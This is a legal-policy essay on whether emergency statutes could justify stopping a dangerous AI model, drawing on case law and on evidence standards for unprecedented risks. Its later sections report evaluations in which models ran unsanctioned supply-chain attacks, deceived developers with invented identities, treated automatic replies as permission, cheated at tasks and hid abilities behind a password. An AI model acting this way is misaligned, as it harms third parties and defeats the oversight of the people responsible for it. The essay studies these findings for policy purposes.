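After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government wanted to detain foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not put on trial. It could not deport many of them, because the Strasbourg court had ruled that no state may send people to a country where they face a real risk of torture. Immigration law also allowed detention only for as long as a deportation reasonably took. Parliament therefore quickly passed a law that let the Home Secretary hold such people indefinitely without charge, and the government derogated from the right to liberty. The authorities detained sixteen people under the law, several of them in Belmarsh prison in London.

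The government relied on al-Qaeda's recent attacks in the United States and Osama bin Laden's threats against Britain. It also had intelligence that foreign nationals in Britain were willing and able to mount similar attacks. A senior Home Office official described growing evidence that terrorists were preparing to use weapons of mass destruction. But the government could not say when or where an attack would come. In October 2001 the Home Secretary told MPs that there was no immediate intelligence of a specific threat to the United Kingdom, and the government repeated this in March 2002.

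Nine of the detainees took their case to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The detainees argued that any emergency was neither actual nor imminent. They also said that it was not temporary, since officials would not suggest when it might end, and that no other European state had found it necessary to derogate. Spain had not done so even though al-Qaeda had attacked it.

The Attorney General replied that an attack could be imminent even if no one could say when it would happen. He said it was enough that a group had shown the capacity and the will to commit an atrocity, was credibly threatening one, and might strike at any time without warning.

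#### Why eight judges accepted the emergency

In December 2004 eight of the nine judges accepted, some reluctantly, that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham reasoned that if Ireland could find an emergency in the modest violence of 1957, Britain could hardly be wrong to find one after 11 September. He also thought the judgment of ministers and Parliament deserved great weight, because they had to predict what people around the world might do and when. He said that such predictions are less reliable than predictions about the tides, and that it would have been irresponsible not to err on the side of safety. Lord Scott had "very great doubt" that the threat was grave enough, and recalled the faulty intelligence that preceded the war in Iraq, but he gave the Home Secretary the benefit of the doubt.

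Lord Hope's reasoning is the most useful for AI. He said the threat of attack was already an emergency for Britain, and distinguished it from the more serious emergency that would arise if an attack were imminent. He said nobody could yet call an attack imminent, and that because terrorists give no warning, there might never be a moment when anyone could.

This is very close to the argument that a badly guarded AI model is a "situation" that threatens serious damage now. A minister could cite Lord Hope to argue that a threat can be an emergency before the threatened attack is imminent. But Lord Hope made this conditional on the government taking only the measures that the present threat required, not those that an imminent attack might justify. For Model A, the present threat might require guards on the server and a ban on releasing the model. It would be harder to show that the threat required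 ministers to destroy the developer's computers.

The government lost on this point. The House of Lords quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention, because the power was disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners. British citizens under the same suspicions remained free. Foreign suspects could also leave for any safe country that would take them, even though they could keep plotting there, and two left. Judges doubted that the danger strictly required indefinite detention when the government was handling the same danger in other ways. A minister who shut down one company's model but left an equally dangerous rival running could face a similar objection.

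#### Lord Hoffmann's dissent

Lord Hoffmann was the only judge to find that there was no emergency. He accepted that the threat of an attack was real, so his objection did not rest on timing. He argued that terrorists could kill many people without threatening "the life of the nation", by which he meant the institutions and values that survive from one generation to the next. He said the Spanish Armada and Nazi Germany had threatened those, but "there is no doubt that we shall survive Al-Qaeda". In his view, the real threat to the nation came from laws like the one that let ministers lock people up without trial.

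His test does not clearly favour opponents of emergency powers over AI, though they may want to quote him. An AI-assisted attack that killed several thousand people would probably not meet the test. A system that killed everyone in the country, or took control of it from the elected government, plainly would if the danger were credible. The CCA's definition of an emergency does not mention the life of the nation and sets a much lower threshold, so his dissent matters mainly when ministers want to suspend human rights.

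#### What the Strasbourg court added

The ruling did not free the detainees, because a declaration of incompatibility does not bind the government. Most of them stayed in custody until March 2005. The detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided it in 2009 as *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*.

The court agreed with the eight British judges that there had been an emergency. It held that the authorities could reasonably fear an "imminent" attack because one might come at any time without warning, and that a state did not have to "wait for disaster to strike" before acting. The judges looked mainly at what the government had known in 2001, though they noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown the danger was real. They also said their case law had never required an emergency to be temporary, since the one in Northern Ireland had lasted for years.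 But they too found the detentions disproportionate and discriminatory, and nine of the eleven applicants won on that ground.

So under the Convention a government can treat a danger as imminent without knowing the date. That removes one obstacle to acting on Model B, and the ruling on temporary emergencies removes another, because an AI danger might last for years. But al-Qaeda already existed, had killed thousands of people two months before the derogation and had said that it wanted to attack Britain, whereas Model B is unfinished and has done nothing. A stolen copy of Model A in the hands of a gang that had already attacked hospitals would be much closer to the al-Qaeda case. If an early version of Model B ignored an order to stop and copied itself elsewhere, the minister would at least have some conduct to rely on, though it might still be unclear whether the system could do serious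 harm.

The judges in both courts also deferred heavily to the government. The European Court of Human Rights gives states a "wide margin of appreciation", or considerable room for their own judgment, in deciding whether an emergency exists. The two rulings therefore show only that a government could reasonably believe in this emergency, not that any undated threat counts as one. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had taken a stricter view in 2002, saying that general appeals to an increased risk of terrorism were not enough without detailed information about a "real and imminent danger".

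A British court interpreting the CCA could find these rulings helpful, but it would not have to follow them on what "about to occur" means. Parliament passed the CCA about a month before the Lords ruled, so its wording cannot be a response to the case. Also, the Convention's test governs when a state may suspend rights, while the CCA governs when ministers may make law without Parliament.

### Certain though distant: the dams on the Danube

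In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build dams and locks on the Danube, mainly at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. It feared the project would ruin the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water and wipe out plants and animals along the river. The dispute went to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, where Hungary argued that a "state of ecological necessity" excused it from the treaty.

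Under international law, necessity can excuse a state for breaking an obligation only if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but rejected its plea of necessity. The judges said fear of a possible peril was not enough, because imminence "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". They added that a peril could be imminent "however far off it might be" if it was already established as certain and inevitable.

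Hungary's evidence fell well short of that. The worst effects at Nagymaros depended on whether the upstream power station ran mainly at times of peak demand, and the two countries had not settled its operating rules. In June 1989 a committee of Hungary's Academy of Sciences reported that nobody could evaluate the environmental effects, and that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the works at Gabčíkovo were complete. Both governments produced extensive scientific evidence, but the court did not have to decide whose was better, because even Hungary's did not show that the damage was certain.

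Many forecasts about AI would fail for the same reason as Hungary's. What Model B does will depend on how its developer trains it, who gets access and how they use it, much as the danger at Nagymaros depended on how engineers ran the power station. The company could also stop the training. An outcome is hard to call inevitable while people can still choose to avoid it, although one could say the same of the hypothetical dam that will collapse unless someone rebuilds it. A court would probably have to ask what will happen if nobody intervenes. Even on that test, the engineers would have to be close to certain, so a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would not be enough.

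The court also thought that Hungary had other options, such as putting gravel back into the river to stop the bed from eroding, or treating the river water before people drank it. Hungary had also helped to cause its own difficulty, since it had asked for faster construction only three months before it stopped work. A government that subsidised Model B and then claimed it was an emergency would be in a similar position under international law. But the CCA has no rule against relying on an emergency that ministers helped to create.

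In his dissent in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, Judge Herczegh (1997) found it "somewhat surprising" that the court treated the risks as already known in 1977 but still uncertain. A government that claims an AI emergency could lose on both grounds. Its opponents could argue that the danger was not new, because experts had warned of it for years, and not imminent, because nobody had proved it.

The case is better authority for requiring certainty than for counting distant harms, because Hungary lost and the court never had to apply its remark about far-off perils. Necessity also excuses a state for breaking a promise to another state, and judges keep it narrow so that treaties remain worth signing. A statute that gives a government powers in advance need not be so strict.

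### The last chance: American hazard laws

Several American laws let officials act against an "imminent" hazard whose victims may not fall ill for decades. The best known, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, allows lawsuits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment.

The US Supreme Court considered those words in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996). A restaurant company had removed petroleum-contaminated soil from its land in Los Angeles and wanted the previous owners to pay. It lost because the soil no longer endangered anyone. The court said the threat must be present now, even if its effects are not felt until later. A drum of poison leaking into drinking water can therefore be an imminent danger today even if the cancers appear in twenty years. On this approach, Model A could be an imminent danger now because it is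 on an unsecured server, but Model B would not be one yet unless its training copies are already dangerous.

Under other laws, whether a danger is imminent depends on how long ordinary procedure takes. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical risk is imminent if injury is likely before an ordinary regulation can protect people. Pesticide law is similar. In a 1972 case about the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin, a federal appeals court said that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two that the normal process took would be enough to make a hazard imminent, even without a crisis. In August 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency used its emergency power to stop the sale and use of DCPA, a weedkiller that it considered dangerous to unborn babies. The agency said that it had not taken such a step in almost 40 years.

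The Food and Drug Administration's rules come closest to the idea of a last chance. They allow officials to declare an imminent hazard at any point in the chain of events that may end in harm, even if nobody has been injured. Publishing Model A's weights would be the last point in such a chain at which an order to the company would help.

These laws work better than the other readings when the date of the harm is unknown. Officials need to know only whether Model B is likely to become uncontrollable before Parliament or a regulator could prevent it, not when. If a bill would take four months, they need the engineers' estimate of how likely that is in the next four months.

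But the American rules come from regulatory statutes, so a court could apply them to the CCA only by analogy. Congress deliberately loosened the word "imminent", either by defining it or by adding "may present", and Parliament did neither with "about to occur". Each American law also deals with a familiar kind of product or waste, and gives an expert agency or a court a fairly narrow remedy, such as a clean-up order or a ban on sales. Under the chemicals law, the agency must go to court before it can seize anything. Courts can be generous about timing when the worst mistake is to keep a safe weedkiller off the market for a year, but they may be more careful with a statute that lets ministers do nearly anything an Act of Parliament could do.

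### Power shortages that have not happened

American officials have recently tested whether forecasts can justify wider use of an existing emergency power. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a power station to run if it determines that an emergency "exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or generating facilities, or "other causes". The department had previously used this power mostly for storms, heatwaves and other short crises.

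On 23 May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its planned closure. There was no blackout. The department relied partly on a forecast that the region faced an "elevated risk" of running short of power in the summer if demand was high. A week later it issued a similar order for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania. Each order lasts up to 90 days, but the department kept renewing them, and by the end of 2025 it had also ordered plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado to stay available.

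Michigan's attorney general, other states and environmental groups challenged the Campbell orders in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. They argue that the department has relabelled a long-term policy worry as an emergency. The owner had planned the closure for years, and the regional grid operator had already arranged enough capacity for the summer.

Older rulings give the challengers some help. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1970), another appeals court contrasted section 202(c), which it associated with war and national disaster, with a neighbouring provision for a crisis likely to develop in the foreseeable future. But the department can cite its own regulations, under which a long shortage caused by poor planning can become an emergency.

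The appeals court had not ruled at the start of 2026. Until a court upholds the orders, they show only what officials were willing to claim, so anyone who wants to use them as a precedent should check for a later decision.

The department's case is strongest when judged by the last chance to act. Once a power station closes and its workers leave, it may be impossible to restart in time for a heatwave, so the closing date matters more than the date of any blackout. But the repeated renewals show the weakness of this reading, because if any day could be the last chance to prevent a shortage, the emergency never has to end. A minister who feared Model B could make the same claim each time a set of emergency regulations expired.

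### Which reading fits which words

Britain's phrase "about to occur" fits harm that is near in time. Certainty is not enough, because nobody would say that the total eclipse predicted for Cornwall in September 2090 is about to occur. People also would not usually say that an earthquake is about to hit San Francisco, although one could strike at any moment, so the British phrase seems stricter than "imminent" as the Strasbourg court understood it. A minister who feared an attack without warning would do better to follow Lord Hope and argue that the threat is already an emergency.

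The last chance to prevent harm can still matter under the CCA if the minister chooses the right event as the emergency. Because "about to occur" applies to the emergency, not the damage, the planned publication of Model A's weights could qualify even if the first attack came much later. This does not work for Model B, because the event to be prevented is the loss of control, and nobody knows when that will happen. It might work if the engineers saw signs that they were already losing control.

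Canada's law uses the word "imminent", which is more flexible because judges have given it all three meanings in different fields of law. Canadian criminal law contains something like the last-chance reading. In *R v Lavallee* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal of a woman who had shot her violent partner as he left the room, after he had threatened to kill her later. The court did not think self-defence law required her to wait until an attack was under way.

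Still, extending this reasoning from a woman in danger at home to a cabinet with emergency powers would be a large step. The Emergencies Act also requires the situation to be urgent and temporary, which suggests that the danger must be close in time. A Canadian court would most likely ask whether the accident or outbreak was near, and might accept one that could happen at any moment if the evidence was specific enough. An expectation that Model B will escape at some point would probably not qualify.

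Of the three phrases, Australia's "likely to occur" best fits a harm that is certain but distant. It also covers harms that are only probable, which would not have been enough for the International Court of Justice. If Model B's engineers thought a disastrous loss of control was more likely than not, Australia's Prime Minister could be satisfied that an emergency was likely without naming a date. There must be some practical limit on how distant the harm can be, because a short-lived declaration would be an odd response to a disaster expected in 2040. But given the same letter from the engineers, Australia could probably declare an emergency while ministers in London would still be waiting for a sign that the loss of control was close.

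## What evidence can establish a danger that has no precedent

The engineers who expect Model B to become impossible to control could be wrong. A minister can judge a flood forecaster's warning by how often she has been right before, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because there has never been one. Requiring such a record would prevent ministers from ever acting against the first disaster of its kind, but they could act against anything if they needed no evidence at all. American judges looked for a position between these extremes in the 1970s, when they had to decide what to do about pollution that might be killing people.

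### When a small chance of harm is enough

In the early 1970s, the Reserve Mining Company dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibres that resembled asbestos, and scientists found them in the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. Doctors knew that workers who breathed asbestos dust got cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking small amounts of the fibres was harmful. In April 1974, a trial judge ordered the plant to close immediately, and an appeal court let it reopen two days later.

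In its full decision the next year, *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA*, the appeals court said it could not find that harm was more likely than not. It still held that the company was endangering people's health, because the evidence supported a reasonable medical concern and the feared harm was cancer. But it gave the company time to move its waste onto land rather than closing the plant, which employed about 3,000 people.

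In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a maker of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency order that refiners cut the lead in petrol. The law covered fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the company argued that this required proof of actual harm. A federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, five votes to four. It reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a "lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger people as much as a greater risk of a lesser one. No single study settled whether exhaust fumes were poisoning children. The court let the agency draw a conclusion from many imperfect studies taken together, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

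On this reasoning, the more serious the harm, the less probable it needs to be. A one-in-twenty chance that Model A will black out the whole country might justify stronger measures than an even chance that it will black out a village. But a government that relies on a one-in-twenty chance must still have a good reason to think the chance is one in twenty and not one in twenty thousand.

The House of Lords drew the same distinction more sharply in *Re H* (1996), an English child protection case. A girl had accused her mother's partner of abusing her, and a jury had acquitted him. The local council wanted to take her younger sisters into care as children "likely" to suffer significant harm. The Lords held that harm can be likely without being more probable than not, if there is "a possibility that cannot sensibly be ignored" given how grave the harm would be. Yet the council lost, by three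 votes to two, because it had not proved on the balance of probabilities that the abuse had happened, and it had nothing else to base the prediction on.

If a court took the same approach to AI, a minister could act on a danger whose probability was well below 50%, but the facts behind the prediction would have to be sound. Somebody can check, for example, whether the server is unsecured or whether Model A shut down the simulated grid.

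A British minister could cite these cases only by analogy. "Endanger" is close in meaning to the CCA's "threatens", so the cases support the argument that a badly guarded model is already an emergency. They are much less useful for showing that a harm is "about to occur", because a harm's severity does not make it more imminent. The remedies were also milder than emergency regulations can be. Reserve Mining got several years to change its methods, and refiners reduced the lead in stages. Weak evidence of a terrible harm might similarly justify an order to secure a model but not an order to destroy it.

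### What a 10% chance in ten years means this month

The estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years shows that a danger can be extremely severe but improbable in any 30 days, the longest that one set of emergency regulations can last. Ten years contain about 122 such periods. If the danger is the same in each and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving all of them, the chance of surviving any one is the 122nd root of 0.9, or about 0.99914. The chance of extinction in any 30 days is therefore about 0.09%, or roughly the one in 1,100 already mentioned.

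Multiplying that chance by Britain's population of about 69 million gives the 60,000 expected deaths. This is an average over many periods. The whole population would die in fewer than one in 1,000 of them, with no deaths in the rest.

The figure is weak evidence of imminence because 0.09% is so small and because the calculation assumes that every month is equally dangerous. If so, ministers have no more reason to make regulations this November than they had last March or will have next year.

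The figure is very strong evidence of severity. The North Sea flood of 1953 drowned 307 people in England, and the expected deaths here are almost 200 times as many. It would be hard to defend an official who ignored a danger of that size because it was spread over ten years.

Everything depends on the first number, however:

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Chance in any 30 days | Expected deaths in Britain in 30 days |
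|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.57% | 390,000 |
| 10% | 0.09% | 60,000 |
| 1% | 0.008% | 5,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.0008% | 570 |
| 0.001% | 0.000008% | 6 |

Even a one-in-a-thousand risk over ten years implies more expected deaths each month than the 1953 flood caused. But expected deaths are a poor legal test on their own, because a minister could use the same arithmetic for any scenario in which everyone dies, including an alien invasion, if someone put its probability at one in a thousand. The rule against guesses prevents this, so the quality of the evidence for the probability matters more than the multiplication.

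The assumption of a constant rate is probably wrong as well. If AI systems become dangerous only as they improve, most of the ten-year risk lies in the later years and almost none in this month. But this month could also be much worse than average. Suppose Model B's engineers have good grounds to think that the next 30 days of training carry a 2% chance of disaster. That is about 23 times the risk in the average month, and it concerns a particular machine in a particular building. Even a 2% chance is hard to describe as "about to occur", but the engineers have given the minister a reason to act now. An order to pause the training would save lives only if somebody used the pause to make the system safer. Otherwise it would only postpone the danger by 30 days.

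### Why an asteroid forecast is better evidence

A danger can be well established without a precedent. In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 40 to 90 metres across. By 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%. Within a week, new observations reduced that estimate to almost nothing.

No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but the 3.1% estimate came from equations that astronomers test every night by predicting where many thousands of other asteroids will be. The European Space Agency's separate calculation peaked at 2.8%. People working independently could start from the same observations and get nearly the same answer, and they all revised it when new observations came in.

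Hurricane forecasts are even easier to check. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone on its maps to show where a storm's centre may go. It bases the cone's width on its own forecast errors over the previous five years, so that the centre should stay inside about two-thirds of the time. Because the Center publishes those errors, a minister who has never studied meteorology can rely on the cone.

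AI researchers have no equivalent of the equations or the cone. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would eventually cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording, which would not affect an astronomer's estimate. Most of the questions also set no ten-year limit, so the answers are not directly comparable with the figures in the table above.

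More discussion does not seem to bring the two sides together. Also in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people argue about AI risk for several weeks. The worried group ended with a median estimate of a 20% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed nearly everyone or permanently ruined humanity's prospects. The sceptics' median was 0.12%. The groups also looked for evidence that could emerge by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

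These surveys predate the AI systems that worried governments in 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds since. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a call for an international ability to slow AI development, which shows that concern is common inside the companies. But employees chose whether to sign, so we can't infer the typical employee's view from the signatures. Signing also doesn't indicate how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is.

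Experts have also misjudged the much nearer future. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break in. A model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did so at the first attempt. AISI had underestimated the danger, so a minister who relied on its forecast would have been too relaxed, though a sceptic could reasonably say that people who cannot forecast one year ahead should not make laws based on ten-year forecasts.

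Disagreement does not by itself rule out action, since the scientists in *Ethyl* disagreed too. But they disagreed about how to interpret blood samples and air measurements, while much of the argument about AI extinction concerns systems that nobody has built. The British government has so far treated expert concern as a reason for research. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan said that many experts took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously, but that the government would legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist", according to Parallel Parliament. If ministers do not yet think expert opinion is enough for an ordinary law, it would be odd for them to say it is enough for an emergency one.

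### What a capability test can prove

A capability finding avoids much of this disagreement because it concerns a system that exists. In the Zero Energy test, for example, the models began with access to the simulated network but no login details, and had to take control of its research systems. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

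AISI also reports that no security staff were watching the test network and that it had switched off the models' safeguards and one important Windows protection. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Help Net Security reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on hacking, warned against taking the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

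A test can also make a model look safer than it is. According to Engadget, AISI said that its results showed the models' minimum abilities, not their limits. The models might have done more with better tools or a skilled human partner. A model may also fail on purpose. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless someone gave it a password. Failure is therefore only weak evidence that a model can't do something, whereas success shows that it can under the test conditions.

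Results are more persuasive when separate testers reach them by different methods. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", after the model built a working attack on a web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports that the model could solve 63% of easy real-world hacking tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of medium tasks, up from 15%. None of these tests is conclusive, but neither was any of the lead studies in *Ethyl*. A minister could probably use these results to establish that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessors.

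It is a long way from there to a catastrophe. Take the grid test on Model A, which succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, and suppose that the chances over the next year are as follows:

- a 20% chance that criminals get hold of the model
- a 10% chance that they then use it against the grid
- a 95% chance that the attack works as it did in the test
- a 50% chance that the grid's own engineers fail to stop it

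Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 1%. The test supports only the 95%, and I made up the others. Real figures would have to come from security inspectors, the police or intelligence agencies, and the electricity companies. A mistake in any of them would change the answer as much as a mistake in the test. If the inspectors found that criminals had already stolen the model, the 20% would become 100% and the overall chance would rise to almost 5%, even though Model A's abilities had not changed.

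### What GPT-6 Astra did without being asked

In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether Astra would attack people whom nobody had told it to attack. The researchers gave the model a hacking challenge in a simulation and watched for "supply-chain attacks" on software outside the challenge. In a supply-chain attack, a hacker corrupts a piece of software to reach everyone who uses it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

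In some runs Astra invented people to deceive software developers, and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were permitted targets, the attacks still occasionally happened.

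This evidence is about conduct, which is closer than ability to what people mean by losing control. The 29.2% figure comes from a search for a kind of failure that AISI had already seen in an earlier incident, so it is not the rate at which Astra attacks strangers in ordinary sessions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that another AI model simulated the outside world and sometimes made mistakes that Astra noticed. A model that knows it is in a simulation may behave better or worse than it otherwise would, and AISI named this as the main limit on its results.

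AISI had also switched off the safeguards that screen for hacking, which its paper says would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Customers who use Astra through OpenAI's service get these safeguards, so the result is fairly weak evidence of what would happen when they use it. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without them. The 29.2% is therefore stronger evidence for a minister's order to protect the model from theft than for an order to withdraw it from the public.

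OpenAI's own tests seem to contradict AISI's. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised payments or bypassing controls, in simulated browsing and office work. Both results may be correct, because a model can become more careful in office work and less careful in a hacking contest. But if the case went to court, each side could cite a credible test.

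### One incident or a pattern

AISI became interested in supply-chain attacks after an accident in one of its hacking tests. In July 2026 it discovered that models in the test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It found 19 such actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

An incident like this proves that the behaviour can happen outside a simulation, but not how often or why. The agents had internet access but no explicit instructions on what they could use it for, which OpenAI says AISI identified as a possible cause. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had connected the agents to the internet and disabled their safeguards. If careless instructions explain the incident, the remedy is better instructions, which do not require emergency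 powers.

Evidence of a pattern would make that explanation less convincing. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), used 100 varied simulations to measure how common the conduct was. Astra's attacks after AISI had tightened the rules also suggest that unclear wording was not the whole cause. The Decoder reported that in separate AISI tests, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models examined tried to cheat at hacking tasks, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. As recently as December 2025, AISI had reported that none of the models it tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

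This looks like a worsening trend, and a minister could fairly say so, but some of the change may be due to AISI looking harder. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from one institute and one type of task, in which the models were told to hack something. And even widespread cheating on tests does not yet show a pattern of serious damage, such as disruption to the electricity supply.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sensibly suggests that officials group small incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period, then judge each group as a whole, as European financial regulators already require banks to do with computer failures. Ten minor escapes through the same flaw would count for more than ten unrelated accidents. This would help a minister show that a dangerous "situation" existed, because the shared flaw would be a condition that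 engineers could find and test.

### What a warning is worth

Courts have long given extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. English judges used to admit a dead person's statement if it was against that person's financial interest, on the theory that people rarely invent facts that lose them money. An AI company's warning that its own products might kill everyone seems to qualify, since it could hurt the company's business. The Ethyl Corporation, by contrast, spent years insisting that leaded petrol was safe.

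But such a warning may not go against an AI company's interest. Saying that a product may be too powerful to control implies that it is very powerful, which may attract investors. Strict rules may also hurt a small competitor more than the company that asked for them. A minister therefore can't assume that a warning is true merely because an AI company gave it. This doesn't show that the warnings are insincere, and many of the people who give them said the same things before they had anything to sell.

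A company's actions on a specific product are better evidence than its general warnings. Perez notes that when the US government moved against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic may have been right, and its reply is consistent with worrying about future models. But the reply suggests that a company finds it easier to issue general warnings than to admit problems with a model it is selling. If the head of Model A's company wrote that Model A itself was unsafe and took it off the market, that letter would deserve much more weight than one about the next version.

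An engineer's expertise also covers only part of what a forecast of extinction depends on. An engineer who has watched Model B ignore instructions is an excellent witness to that, but has no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals could recover from an attack or whether soldiers could cut off a data centre in time. Academic critics usually have less money at stake, but they have seen less of the systems. A minister should therefore give more weight to what the engineer saw than to the percentage at the end of the letter, and should ask for the logs.

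### What evidence should trigger a stop

Perez argues that any power to stop a machine must settle what can physically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. He calls the last two "epistemic triggers" and "epistemic standing". The CCA sets out who may act but contains almost nothing about evidence or expertise.

In Perez's simplest example, an escalator, the evidence is a person caught in the steps, and anyone who sees it may press the red button. A chemical plant is harder, because a bystander cannot see that a reaction is about to run out of control. Engineers therefore fix the danger levels in advance, and trained operators act when instrument readings reach them. With AI, Perez says, the regulated company largely decides whether the danger level has been reached, and the system may be able to corrupt the evidence. In the AI laws and policies he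 surveyed, he found only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company's judgement, one in South Korea and one in Vietnam.

Regulators can order a stop before they have a full explanation. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 within days of a second crash, before investigators had established the cause. But by then two similar aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Perez also notes that when the US government suspended all deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, a judge blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Evidence about Model A would similarly be a poor basis for shutting down every large model in Britain.

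Perez's most troubling point is that a fall in the number of incidents may be bad news. A more capable system could learn which misbehaviour people would notice and avoid it until they could no longer respond. This possibility is a good reason to stay cautious after a year with few incidents. But it is a dangerous basis for emergency powers, because a minister could treat both incidents and their absence as proof of the same threat, leaving a developer no way to rebut the claim. A court that accepted the argument would have to insist on other evidence, such as a test in which the model behaved differently when given signs that it was unobserved.

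Gomez and colleagues propose a more practical trigger. They think officials should escalate a case before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and nobody can see both the cause and its effects. The second condition is stricter than the standard in *Ethyl*, under which a low probability of a sufficiently terrible harm would be enough. They also list three events that should prompt immediate escalation: a model helping someone with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its model. Each event involves a particular system, so someone can investigate whether it has happened. However, the proposal concerns when governments should alert one another, and an event that justifies an alert may not justify seizing a data centre.

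These ideas suggest that a persuasive file would identify one model and show what it could do, using results reproduced by someone other than its developer. It would include a fact from outside the test, such as a theft or an escape, that explained why the usual safeguards would not hold. It would also give a range of probabilities, with reasons, and specify what new information would lower them. The worse the possible outcome, the lower those probabilities could be and still be persuasive. A ten-year forecast could be included as background, but the file should be convincing without it.

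It is harder to decide whose knowledge should count, because the people who know most work for the developer. Perez would give outside evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models and dispute the company's findings, and would require officials to respond when a hospital or bank that uses a system reports trouble. Such users can notice things the developer has missed. In July 2026 the staff of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, stopped an intrusion before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

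AISI is the obvious source of independent evidence for a British minister, but it has mostly relied on developers' consent to test their models. A company that feared a shutdown order could withdraw its consent, and the minister would then have to decide how much the refusal counted as evidence of danger.

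## What the minister must believe and how courts check it

In Britain, the minister decides whether Model A is an emergency, and a judge who reviews the emergency regulations asks only whether the minister had a lawful basis for that decision. How closely the judge looks depends partly on the belief standard in the statute and partly on how much the country's courts usually trust ministers.

### Three standards, from loosest to strictest

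The loosest common wording is "it appears". In New Zealand, the minister can declare a national emergency if it "appears" that one may occur. This wording suits a minister who must act quickly on incomplete reports.

The CCA and Australia's 2020 Act use the next standard, "is satisfied". This wording suggests that the minister has considered the matter and reached a firm view, though the view is still the minister's own.

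"Believes on reasonable grounds", as in Canada's Emergencies Act, is the strictest of the three because it requires more than the minister's sincerity. The grounds must exist and be good enough to persuade a sensible outsider, but they need not show that an emergency is more likely than not. In *Mugesera* (2005), an immigration case, the Supreme Court of Canada said reasonable grounds require more than suspicion but less than the ordinary civil standard of proof.

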